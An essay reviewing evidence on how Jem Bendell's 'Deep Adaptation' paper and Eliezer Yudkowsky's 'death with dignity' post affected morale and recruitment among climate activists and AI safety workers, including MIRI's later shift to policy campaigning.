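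*A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* followed activists and volunteers. After six months their distress about the climate had risen, but so had their hope, wellbeing and sense of connection with others. They described setbacks and hostility along with friendship and purpose. People can evidently become more distressed without losing hope, at least when they act with others. This supports Bendell's emphasis on community more than his emphasis on accepting collapse, which the researchers did not study.

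Believing that action works seems to help activists continue. In *What's in It for Them?*, a qualitative study of adolescent climate activists, all the participants were generally confident that they were making a difference. One 18-year-old said that brief doubts made the work feel "like a waste of time and energy". But in *Hope and Fear*, a survey of students in Northern California, 86 per cent agreed that collective action would help, while 25 per cent had joined a climate protest and 18 per cent had joined an environmental organisation outside college. Reassuring people that they can succeed may therefore not be enough to make them activists.

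### Messages about human extinction from AI

The evidence on AI is much thinner. In March 2026 Harvard University hosted a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent.

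People who knew little about the subject changed their minds most, with 60 per cent raising their estimates and none lowering them. Among self-described experts, 20 per cent lowered their estimates and none raised them. The participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

The question was about unimpeded AI development, so it measured how serious people thought the danger was. Someone could answer 99 per cent and still expect governments to stop it in time. In his 2022 forecast, Yudkowsky saw little hope that this would happen.

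*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a similar attempt to persuade AI experts with short readings, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment. Afterwards the experts were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Many of Yudkowsky's readers in 2022 already knew the arguments, so his post may have changed their estimates less than the Harvard event changed those of newcomers. Neither study measured whether anyone worked harder, changed career or gave up, and no known experiment on AI has done so.

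### Why the results fit the two texts only loosely

The messages in the 63-country experiment were designed to take at most five minutes, and participants did the tasks immediately afterwards. Bendell and Yudkowsky asked professionals to reconsider work they might do for decades. If a researcher leaves AI safety, the field may lose years of training, which matters more than someone closing a tedious web page after reading bad news. The researcher also has colleagues to talk to and knows enough to dispute the forecast.

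Community also affects how people respond to bleak messages. Bendell's readers could join groups to grieve and make plans, and Yudkowsky's could argue with him and compare ways of coping on LessWrong. Someone taking an online survey alone has nobody to help them through the first shock. If Bendell is right that despair can lead to new purposes, a half-hour test would measure the despair but not what follows. It would also miss slow exhaustion in people who seemed motivated at first.

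An experiment's result can also depend on which outcome it measures. If a reader of Bendell stopped planting trees and started organising neighbourhood food supplies, researchers using the tree-planting task would see only a loss of effort. Bendell would count the change as a success, while his critics would count it as the diversion from cutting emissions they had feared. Researchers would have to measure both kinds of work to show whether total effort had fallen or only shifted.

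A closer test would recruit people already working on climate change or AI safety and randomly assign them to discussion groups. Some groups would discuss evidence that the danger is grave. Others would discuss the same evidence and a forecast of near-certain failure, and half of these groups would also learn Bendell's questions or Yudkowsky's measure. A year later, the researchers would record what all the participants were working on, including those who had left the field. The Deep Adaptation Forum's surveys of its members and the testimony of AI researchers cover more relevant people than the general public, but they include no comparison between randomly assigned groups.

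## What Deep Adaptation did to morale and recruitment among climate activists

Thousands of people who took Bendell's forecast seriously joined networks devoted to it, and a few hundred answered surveys about how taking part had affected them. Organisers of Extinction Rebellion also described the paper's effect on them. Most of this evidence suggests that people kept going, but nearly all of it comes from people who stayed involved, and Bendell or his colleagues collected much of it.

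### How many people the paper reached

Bendell told Grist that about 300 strangers emailed him in the month after the paper came out, some of them distressed. In early 2019 so many people tried to download the paper that his server crashed twice. Bendell (2019) explained in *Positive Deep Adaptation group on Facebook* that many who got in touch had no professional involvement and were retired, or busy with other jobs and families. He opened the Facebook group for them in March 2019 and launched the Deep Adaptation Forum a week later for people who wanted to work together.

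| Date | Reach |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | About 1,500 members in a LinkedIn group for professionals |
| July 2019 | Over 500,000 downloads; over 4,000 members in the Facebook group |
| Early 2020 | Over a million downloads; about 10,000 members in the Facebook group, 6,000 newsletter subscribers and 2,000 members in the professional network |
| 2022 | 23 affiliated groups around the world |
| Second half of 2025 | At least 700 people at the Forum's free online events |
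| April 2026 | Over 25,000 members in the Hungarian Facebook group |

The download figures come from Bendell, who stopped counting after the first million. In February 2020 he estimated that the Forum engaged around 15,000 people, supported by over 50 volunteers and five freelancers. That is one person for every sixty or seventy downloads. Some people probably downloaded the paper more than once, but most readers evidently never joined the Forum, so its surveys could not reach them.

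Bendell stopped running the Forum day to day at the end of September 2020. In *Deep Adaptation is up to you as founder transitions*, he wrote that he hoped this would help people see Deep Adaptation as something to work out for themselves (Bendell, 2020). The Forum has since become a much smaller organisation. According to its *Donating to the DA Forum* page, last updated in July 2026, its yearly income fell from £62,270 in 2022–23 to £11,800 the next year and £6,800 in 2025–26. Unpaid volunteers have run it since 2023. Thirty-five donors now give about £450 a month, and more than half of the budget goes on software and technical support. The organisers say they want to pay the bills rather than grow, and they still offer about a dozen kinds of online group each month.

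People can leave an online forum to do something nearer home, so a shrinking budget does not show that members lost heart. When organisers polled the Facebook group for the Deep Adaptation Forum's *Dreaming DAF 2022* (2022), the most common wish, chosen by 30 per cent, was for ways to connect with other members locally. In *Approaching the 5th Anniversary of the Deep Adaptation Forum*, Bendell (2023) wrote that he would join a local group if there were one where he lived.

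Hungarians have come closest to meeting this wish. Their branch is the largest in the world and meets in person in 16 places. Besides emotional support, it has offered self-defence classes and training in permaculture, a way of growing food that imitates natural ecosystems. Krisztina Csapó, a mental health professional who moderates its Facebook page, told Grist that it is for people brave enough to face reality.

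### What members reported in 2020

The best-known evidence on morale comes from two surveys that Bendell and Cavé (2020) reported in *Does anticipating societal collapse motivate pro-social behaviours*. Dorian Cavé was a doctoral student at Bendell's university and worked for the Forum. Bendell and Cavé invited over 10,000 people in the Forum's networks to take part and received 168 responses to the first survey, in January and February 2020, and 107 to the second, over two weeks in May.

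| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Taking part had made them less isolated | 73.2% |
| It had made them more curious | 53% (2.4% less curious) |
| It had made them less apathetic | 22.3% (2% more apathetic) |
| It was useful in their professional life (first survey) | 43.6% |
| It was useful in their political activism (first survey) | 39.9% |
| They saw leadership among Deep Adaptation volunteers (second survey) | 60% |

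Almost half of those in the second survey also said they were taking on leadership. One respondent had stopped taking antidepressants after no longer feeling alone. Another had gone back to building a small demonstration site in Portugal. A campaigner with almost 40 years' experience said their will to continue would have weakened without the connections they made through the network. Others described leading meditation classes in schools or talking with the police about preparing for disasters.

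Bendell and Cavé called these data preliminary but concluded that they were enough to reject any hypothesis that expecting collapse neither reduces apathy nor motivates people to help others.

### Whether the surveys support that conclusion

The 275 responses came from fewer than 3 per cent of the people invited, or fewer still if anyone answered both surveys. Members who had lost interest in everything would be unlikely to fill in a questionnaire, and readers who had despaired and never joined would not have received one. The Facebook group's entry rule also kept out most people who had considered the forecast and rejected it.

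Respondents may also have wanted to please the people asking. Bendell had founded the movement, and Cavé was the Forum's acting coordinator while the first survey was open. Bendell later co-supervised Cavé's doctoral thesis, *Connecting to make a difference* (Cavé, 2023).

An even larger sample would not have solved the main problem, which is that the questions about emotions concerned the effects of joining the Forum, not of expecting collapse. For example, a woman who campaigns for ten hours a month might give up after reading the paper, then join the Forum and start campaigning again for four hours a month. She could truthfully report that the Forum had made her less isolated and less apathetic, even though she was campaigning six hours a month less than before she read the paper.

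The surveys also had no comparison group. People who join a choir or a tree-planting charity may also feel less isolated. The second survey took place early in the pandemic, when lockdowns kept many people at home and any friendly online group might have helped.

The 39.9 per cent who found the Forum useful in their activism amount to about 67 people, which is enough to disprove the claim that everyone who expects collapse gives up on politics. About eleven times as many respondents felt less apathetic as felt more apathetic, so the Forum probably helped many of the people who stayed and answered. But Mann and other critics were worried about the paper's overall effect on the public, and the answers of 67 activists are not enough to judge whether that effect was good or bad. A survey of this kind might reach only the readers the forecast energised, even if it discouraged many more.

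In *A Year of Deep Adaptation*, Bendell recalled asking officials at a European Commission talk whether they expected collapse in their lifetimes. About 90 per cent of those in the room did. Yet the responses they discussed were mostly adjustments to the existing economy and ways to steer private investment into cutting emissions. Bendell was disappointed that they had not rethought more, but they had not given up on cutting emissions either, which is what his critics feared people who expected collapse would do. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can expect collapse and go on doing much the same work.

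### More relief than political action

Cavé continued the research with Wendy Freeman, a Forum volunteer. They used participatory action research, in which researchers work with a community's members to study it and try to improve it. In *The Deep Adaptation Forum*, Cavé wrote that he belonged to the Forum's core team, had conducted 25 interviews and had kept a diary to examine his own biases. He rejected the idea that a researcher can stand outside the subject. Readers can allow for his position because he disclosed it, but his research, like the 2020 surveys, lacked an outside check.

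*DAF Collapse Awareness and Community Survey Report* (Cavé, 2022) summarises about 60 responses to a Deep Adaptation Forum survey from the second half of 2021. Most respondents thought that collapse had probably or certainly begun. They felt fear, grief and anger, but also love and a greater appreciation of the present. Most had found relief and acceptance in the Forum. Many had changed their lives, or were starting to, because they expected collapse. They took part in the Forum mainly to find a community, stay informed and help others.

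Cavé (2022), in *Views on Unlearning and Radical Collective Change in the Deep Adaptation Forum*, examined these changes more closely through two smaller surveys between November 2021 and March 2022. He analysed 17 responses from members of three online groups and 15 from the wider network. He asked what habits and assumptions people had let go of, or "unlearned", and whether the Forum was helping to change society.

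The most enthusiastic answers came from eight members of the Earth Listening circle, who met weekly to meditate on their connection with nature. All eight said it had inspired or motivated them. One had taken up anti-racism work. Another, long active in politics, used to feel frantic and now worked with a more balanced sense of urgency. Six had become or were becoming more involved in the Forum itself, which is a form of recruitment, though not necessarily to climate activism.

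In the wider network, 11 of the 15 thought the Forum was contributing to the change they wanted, often on a tiny scale. But most of their examples were changes in themselves, such as listening better or feeling less anger. Five hoped for radical changes to politics and the economy. Three of them wanted to pursue these changes through self-reliant local communities and withdraw from larger political questions. One recommended building such communities "almost to the point of ignoring national and global politics", and no longer believed in seeking change at a higher level. Cavé called it debatable whether local community-building affects the global economy.

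This is some evidence of the withdrawal from politics that Lent feared, but it comes from only a handful of people, who may have distrusted governments before they read Bendell. Not everyone had withdrawn. A member of the Business and Finance group who campaigned on tax justice and corporate responsibility said that the group's discussions and the campaign had informed each other.

That group otherwise had the weakest results. One of its five respondents reported no meaningful change, and two said the group had not led them to set new goals or start new activities. One complained that nobody had seriously studied how money works, and another that men dominated the conversation. The group met less often than the others and had fewer regular members, which may explain the difference. Still, in this very small sample, the members closest to the paper's intended audience reported less change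 than those who came to meditate.

Some of the Forum's active volunteers had no interest in radical social change or did not expect any. Cavé inferred that people may take part whether or not they hope to change society. Someone who only wants company in a frightening time has good reason to join, but their joining helps a climate campaign only if that company also helps them act.

### What Extinction Rebellion's organisers said

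On 28 February 2020, four members of Extinction Rebellion emailed stronger testimony about activism to the BBC, which had asked about the paper's influence. Bendell and Cavé later published the members' statements.

Andrew Medhurst, Extinction Rebellion's finance director, was working for a pension company in late 2018. He wrote that "Deep Adaptation" made him question his purpose and that Extinction Rebellion gave him a new one, adding, "Giving up? No chance!" Sarah Lunnon, who worked on the movement's political strategy, said that reading the paper made her reconsider her involvement in traditional politics and value her relationships with loved ones more. Her activism had increased, and on the day she spoke she had been at a youth climate strike in Bristol with her 14-year-old daughter.

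Rupert Read, then a spokesperson for Extinction Rebellion, wrote that preparing for collapse makes the possibility feel real, and so can be "a massive motivator for radical action" to prevent or soften it. He said this had led many people to join. Gail Bradbrook, a co-founder, called "Deep Adaptation" deeply influential across the movement.

These statements disprove the claim that the paper could only discourage people. Medhurst describes the change most clearly, naming both his previous job and the work he took up afterwards. But all four were prominent in the movement when they wrote, so the group excludes readers who had dropped out. They also knew that critics had accused the paper of encouraging people to give up, and three of them wrote to deny this or to stress that they were still acting.

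Read, Bradbrook and Lunnon were also less certain of failure than Bendell. Read wrote of the "possibility/probability" of collapse. Bradbrook said that not everyone in the movement accepted that collapse was inevitable and that some might prefer "extremely likely". Lunnon accepted that people might lose much of what they cherish, but wrote that "the future is not yet set". Their testimony supports the view that a very grave warning can move people to act, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when people are sure that they will fail.

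Inside Climate News found a similar pattern in 2021 among scholars who had signed a public warning about collapse. None of those interviewed thought despair or paralysis was the right response, though the reporter had expected resignation and gloom. Peter Kalmus, a NASA climate scientist, said there was "not even a tiny part of me that feels like giving up", but he also did not think humanity was doomed. Krista Hiser, who teaches writing in Hawaii, had gone further towards accepting collapse. She compared learning about the climate to riding in a lift whose cable is about to snap. She still brought climate change into her courses, and found comfort in focusing on the bright spots in her life and work. Hiser is better evidence than Kalmus of how acceptance affects people, but people who sign public letters are already unusually willing to act.

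### Readers who were distressed or withdrew

No known study has counted the readers who sought therapy, left a campaign or stopped working on the climate because of Deep Adaptation. The available evidence comes from individuals and from people who help them. Grist reported that some readers were so shaken that they left their jobs or moved to places they thought would be safer. Leaving a job can lead to more activism, as it did for those who joined Extinction Rebellion. Moving is closer to withdrawal, though people who move may become active in their new communities.

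Maya Frost runs a consultancy that helps women turn grief about the state of the world into creative energy. She credits Bendell with popularising the subject and thinks that groups like his help people feel less alone. But she has also worked with people who were starting to recover until another conversation about collapse devastated them. She compared meeting every week to discuss how bad things are to "ripping off the scab every week". Both accounts can be true, because her clients have sought help, so she probably sees more of the people whom such groups upset, while the Forum's surveys probably reached more of those whom they comforted.

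Machado de Oliveira described five common responses to the idea of collapse. Some people avoid the subject, some arm themselves and protect what they own, and some decide to enjoy life while they can. Others no longer want to live in a world that is losing its beauty, a feeling she has struggled with herself. Still others decide that human beings are the problem. None of these responses involves campaigning. She gave no figures for how common each one is, but her list helps balance surveys in which nearly everyone reports growth.

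Bendell's own morale rose and fell. He told Grist that his research in 2017 left him "raw, cracked open" and without his old sense of purpose. The arguments over the paper later wore him down, and he wanted to leave the subject for nature, spirituality and music. He returned to it after listening on a beach in Bali to a message from Clare Farrell, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, who told him to get "on the front foot". He still panics at times, but says that the panic no longer consumes him and that nobody can stay in despair for ever. His experience fits his claim that people can come through despair to new work, but it took him years, and he had friends who shared his concerns and, for part of that time, a salary.

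### Other causes of the surge in climate activism

Climate protest grew quickly in 2018 and 2019, and the paper was only one of many possible reasons. Grist notes that alarming forecasts were already popular when the paper appeared. Wallace-Wells's article had spread widely the year before, and scientists were warning about tipping points. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament. That October the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Campaigners turned this into a deadline, which gave people a reason to protest at once and, unlike Bendell's forecast, implied they could still succeed.

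The order of events also limits how much credit the paper deserves. Activists founded Extinction Rebellion in the spring of 2018, before Bendell released the paper in July, so it could have helped the movement grow but could not have caused its founding. Bendell made the narrower claim that a conference his university co-organised in September 2018 inspired some participants to help with the movement's launch at the end of October. He also wrote that a retreat in Devon strengthened friendships that activists carried into the protests of spring 2019. At both events people met one another as well as hearing the forecast, and the meetings may have mattered more.

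The surge in activism may also have brought readers to the paper. Bendell's server crashed about seven months after the release, when he had noticed "an upsurge in people discussing the calamitous state of our climate". It is more likely that newly worried people went looking for an explanation and found his than that the paper drove the surge by itself, which would not explain why interest jumped then. Some would have joined a protest first and heard about the paper from other protesters. That would make it influential within Extinction Rebellion, as Bradbrook said, but not the reason they joined.

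A survey could help separate these possibilities by asking activists when they first read the paper, when they first protested and what else had alarmed them. Researchers would also need to find people who read it and never protested. Medhurst's account is good evidence that the paper helped recruit him, but without those people nobody can say how many others it recruited or how many it put off.

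## What the dignity post did to morale and recruitment in AI safety

No known survey has asked Yudkowsky's readers what they did after reading the "death with dignity" post, so the evidence is even more limited than Bendell and Cavé's. It comes mainly from the 546 comments under the post and from a few people who later met newcomers to the field. Readers who felt little had little reason to comment. Many commenters wrote within days of the post, before they could know whether they would keep to their plans.

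### Readers who decided to work on alignment

One commenter wrote that seeing so many people vote for the post "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", doubted that it would make anyone happier or more productive, and asked its admirers to explain themselves. One admirer wrote that the post, together with a technical report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, had "finally convinced me to try to solve alignment". This reader thought the plan for using the report's results was unworkable, and decided to try because they no longer expected the experts to succeed.

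The reader planned to spend four days that month seeing whether they could make any progress, probably starting with a mathematical definition of human values. They lived in Europe, knew of no suitable organisations there, and expected alignment to remain a hobby.

Another reader also decided not to leave the problem to the experts, and was rather happy at the thought of living to see a utopia. Someone else resolved to "somewhat radically re-orient my life" but did not say how. A reader with a well-paid job found the prospect of dying soon motivating and was considering looking for ways to prevent it, but would "probably go into art" if the chance of success were literally zero. Yudkowsky had written "0%", and Bensinger explained only in the comments that the figure was not literal, so such a reader's choice might have depended on whether they read the comments.

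Some commenters gave newcomers practical help. One directed several to an introductory AGI safety course and to careers advisers, and a school student applied for a fellowship after another commenter mentioned it. This help may have done as much as the forecast to recruit people. Yudkowsky had told someone who wanted to enter the field at "the eleventh hour" that he had no advice, because he could not tell what would still make a difference.

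The best evidence that the post drew people into the field came later. One commenter, who occasionally talked to newcomers, would not have been surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of the post. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought this quite unlikely, though he said it might depend on who counts as having entered the field. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought "most" was a high bar, but newcomers had often mentioned the post to him over the previous year or two, more than any other post.

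These reports are more useful than promises made on the day the post appeared, because they concern people who had joined the field. But Habryka runs the site where Yudkowsky published the post, so the newcomers he meets are unusually likely to have read it, and he would not have met the people it deterred from joining.

The newcomers typically gave as their reason either that they had not realised how dire the situation looked or that they had assumed MIRI was dealing with it. The second reason does not depend on a forecast of near-certain failure, because people who learn that nobody is dealing with a problem have a reason to act even if it would be easy to solve.

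One LessWrong commenter wrote that the post had led them to give up faith in MIRI, stop believing that it was working on a plan to solve the problem, and accept responsibility for getting it solved. MIRI might have recruited people like this commenter just by saying clearly that it had no promising plan, as Soares had nearly done in December 2020.

### Readers who lost heart or turned elsewhere

A final-year computer science student at MIT gave the clearest account of the opposite effect. The student and two friends were about to begin master's degrees, and all three had seriously considered working on AI. After reading the post, the student and one of the friends decided against it. The student reasoned that if Yudkowsky was right, trying was hopeless, so their only hope was that he was wrong and either the problem was easy or the field was somewhat ridiculous.

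Christiano replied that Yudkowsky could be wrong about something without the field being ridiculous. He added that many people in the field considered Yudkowsky wildly overconfident, and that this was the most common view among those with meaningful AI experience. Bensinger pointed out that a low chance of success is not zero, and that the student was adopting a hopeful assumption because the alternative seemed hopeless, which the post had warned against.

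It is unclear whether AI safety lost a recruit. The student had become interested in AI as a way to cure ageing, not out of fear of it, and might have ended up making AI systems more powerful. Habryka thought it better for people without a plan for making AI safer to stay out of AI. In the same conversation, the student was still choosing between a cryptocurrency company and a master's degree in AI.

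Ladish gave the main evidence about the morale of someone already in the field. In the comments under *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wrote that he had spoken the day before to a leading alignment researcher, whose motivation "had taken a hit" from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish was fairly sure the effect was real but did not know how large it was. Yudkowsky had been repeating this message, so the researcher's loss of motivation may have begun before the post appeared in April.

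One such case could matter more than several recruits. If a leading researcher who works 250 days a year got a tenth less done, the loss would equal 25 days of work. Six newcomers who each spent four days on alignment would contribute 24 days, few of them as productive as the researcher's. But a single newcomer who built a career in the field would more than make up for the loss. Nobody knows how many readers belong in each group, so the comments cannot show whether the post increased or reduced useful work.

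Many reactions were about distress more than work. The post brought one reader to tears. Another said they had no way to face reality without feeling terrible, and went drinking. Someone else knew three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. But another reader felt calmer and liked the frankness. One commenter doubted that anybody would find the post demotivating, since it replaced a goal people could not control with one they could. Another replied that nobody wants to work on a problem they are bound to fail at.

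The reader who had cried thought AI researchers needed better guidance on mental health, and guessed that between 10 and 40 per cent of them were hurt pretty badly by thinking about doom every day. Scammell and DivineMango's collection of mental health resources suggests that others saw a need too, but it does not show how many people needed help.

A climate activist from the group Scientist Rebellion told this reader that depression had become a main threat to the activist's own movement, because some members were too depressed to act. The movement had responded with training sessions, events and teams devoted to the problem, and it asked members which useful actions they found rewarding enough to continue for another ten years. The activist said this was working, and that people did not need optimism to find "the kind of hope that drives action". This was one person's impression, but it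 suggests that a movement can do something about despair without changing its forecast.

### What outsiders made of the pessimism

Some readers came to the post knowing little about the argument behind it. One opened it because they recognised Yudkowsky's name from his essays on rationality, and asked why everyone on the site agreed that AI would inevitably kill off humanity. Several people replied that not everyone did. Another reader was looking for an introduction to AI risk and chose the post for its striking title. This reader feared that most visitors would read only the title or the summary, and that the post would be useful to technology leaders who dismissed worried people as "doomers".

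Another commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AGI, partly because he regarded Yudkowsky as a respected alarmist in the field. He also thought the community around Yudkowsky seemed like a cult, and gave examples from long before 2022. His opinion is evidence that Yudkowsky's reputation kept some people away, but not that this post did. Someone else in the discussion argued that without Yudkowsky, far fewer people would have heard of the problem or believed in it. Both could be true, since the same bluntness may attract some people and repel others.

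### MIRI after April 2022

MIRI became quieter after the post. It sent no newsletter between July 2022 and April 2024, according to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024). Its spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020, when its staff was largest, to a low of $5.4 million in 2022.

MIRI's smaller budget is more likely to have come from the failure of its main research project than from despair caused by the post. MIRI announced that failure in December 2020, over a year before the post, and then began scaling back and looking for a better plan. The failure probably explains the post's gloom as well. MIRI still supported some research in 2021 and 2022, and its staff published long discussions with other people working on the danger from AI.

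MIRI chose a new direction in 2023. According to the strategy it published the next year, its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hopeful that governments might act. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had written an article for *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new AI training runs. It was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and MIRI's staff were surprised by how reasonable many people's reactions were.

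MIRI therefore prioritised policy and public communication over research. Its main aim became an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down dangerous projects later. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 helps to explain the urgency. Their median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years, though one estimate of 52 years raised the average to 14.6.

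MIRI was hiring again by April 2024. Malo Bourgon had replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares had become president. Stewart had recently joined the communications team, which expected to grow significantly. A new group researching the technical side of AI regulation had two members, and MIRI wanted five to eight by the end of the year.

One member of MIRI's staff disagreed with the change in a note to the strategy, arguing that the organisation was better at research than at public campaigning and should concentrate on technical work that could help regulators. On the Effective Altruism Forum, many readers welcomed the new direction, but one expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to succeed mainly at "dissuading people from doing technical research". A well-funded campaign could harm recruitment more than a single gloomy post, because it can repeat the message for years.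 But MIRI also wanted to recruit people for policy work, so a fall in the number of alignment researchers would not necessarily mean that fewer people were working on the danger.

The campaign's largest project was Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI reported that millions of people had seen interviews with the authors, and that several members of the US Congress had said the book influenced their thinking. MIRI's staff had also drafted an international agreement to halt the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They acknowledged that it was too early to judge the book's effect, and that world leaders were still far from a coordinated response.

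At the end of 2025 MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years. It had about $10 million in reserve and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, so it asked for another $6 million to cover two years. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 had made earlier fundraisers unnecessary, so MIRI's income is not evidence of whether donors became discouraged after the dignity post. MIRI did not know how many of its past supporters would fund campaigning.

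By the time it made its plans for 2026, MIRI had reduced its alignment research to a small amount. It budgeted $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, much of it on policy. About seven people, including Yudkowsky and Soares, worked full-time on communications, and MIRI wanted to hire more. It planned to produce less new material of its own and to help other people warn their own audiences.

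### Whether the campaign continues "death with dignity"

In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would listen to the people who understood the danger, and that listening would not be enough anyway. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Within a year of the post, he was nevertheless asking the whole world to listen.

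Yudkowsky had also been sceptical in the comments. When one reader proposed using propaganda to persuade people to halt computer chip production and shun anyone who made AI more capable, he asked whether the reader thought this would succeed and save the world. He then asked how likely humanity would be to survive even if the plan gained it another three to six years.

MIRI's later strategy is meant to answer both objections. A worldwide agreement would bind Facebook along with its competitors, so no company could take another's place. MIRI also wants a halt with no fixed end, rather than a delay of a few years. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people could use the time to enhance human intelligence, and that these smarter humans could then solve alignment. In April 2022, Yudkowsky doubted there was time for this but favoured starting anyway, because it seemed "a bit more dignified".

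| | April 2022 post | 2024 strategy | 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving alignment in time | Humanity will not do it | Very unlikely | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone |
| Whether people will listen | Not in the end | More than MIRI had expected | Policymakers are more receptive than a year earlier |
| Main task | Improve the odds of survival, however slightly | Win an international halt | Win an international halt |
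| Hope | Survival is "unattainable" | Policy is "very unlikely to save us", but other plans are worse | "the situation is not hopeless" |

The 2024 strategy still fits the acceptance stance. MIRI's leaders expected to fail and chose the plan they thought least likely to fail, as someone collecting dignity points would. They also repeated the post's warning against adding one optimistic assumption after another. In the post, Yudkowsky had already given a reason to speak publicly when he wrote that if humanity did survive, it would be partly because people had talked about the danger.

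By 2025 the message had changed further. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a condition that the 2022 post lacked. A reader can accept all of the book's claims about superintelligence and still think that governments may prevent anyone from building it. This gives newcomers a goal they might achieve, which the MIT student could not find in the post. Yudkowsky and Soares may privately be as pessimistic as before, but they no longer ask the public to assume that humanity will lose.

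MIRI had reasons for not campaigning sooner. One commenter under the post recalled that people in the community had helped convince Elon Musk in 2014 that AI was dangerous. Musk gave $10 million to safety research the next year, but he also helped found OpenAI, and many in the community regard its founding as one of the most damaging events in the field's history. The commenter thought such experiences had discouraged some of the community's leaders from raising the alarm.

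In a later LessWrong discussion of what MIRI had learned, one critic complained that the dignity post should have led to an open examination of what had gone wrong, "not just a pivot". Another participant thought MIRI had changed mainly by becoming much more willing to criticise AI companies openly. If so, MIRI may have appealed more after 2022 to people who wanted to confront those companies and less to people who valued good relations with them.

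### Other reasons why the field changed

AI safety employed many more people in 2025 than in 2022, but the growth alone is weak evidence of the post's effect because so much else happened in between. Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin" in June 2022, about nine weeks after the dignity post. It gave the technical reasons for the same pessimism, and some people had seen it before publication. One commenter voted strongly for the dignity post because of a private draft of "AGI Ruin", which they would have given up several months of their life to read. A newcomer who remembers learning from Yudkowsky in 2022 that the situation was dire could easily be thinking of either text or both.

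AI was also advancing quickly that April. One commenter had asked how much Yudkowsky's forecast depended on AGI arriving soon, and had proposed policies for a world with 15 or 20 years left. Within about a week, new developments convinced the commenter that AGI was more likely to arrive in 5 to 15 years and that it was "time to pull the fire alarm". The commenter then began urging the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, to act faster. The commenter gave faster AI progress as the reason, so the timing alone doesn't show that the dignity post caused the change.

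In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been funding a large new grant programme that included AI safety, and the money stopped. A researcher who left the field that winter might have done so because their funding ended rather than because they had lost hope. At the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI system. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. That year the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the danger. They and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

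These later events could easily have hidden any harm the post did. If it discouraged 50 people from joining the field in 2022 and ChatGPT brought in 500 the next year, the total would still have risen sharply. The later events could also make the post look more successful than it was, because someone alarmed by ChatGPT might then find the post on LessWrong and mention it to Habryka. The people who entered between April and early June 2022 would be the most informative group, since they came before both "AGI Ruin" and ChatGPT, though they too would have seen that spring's new AI systems.
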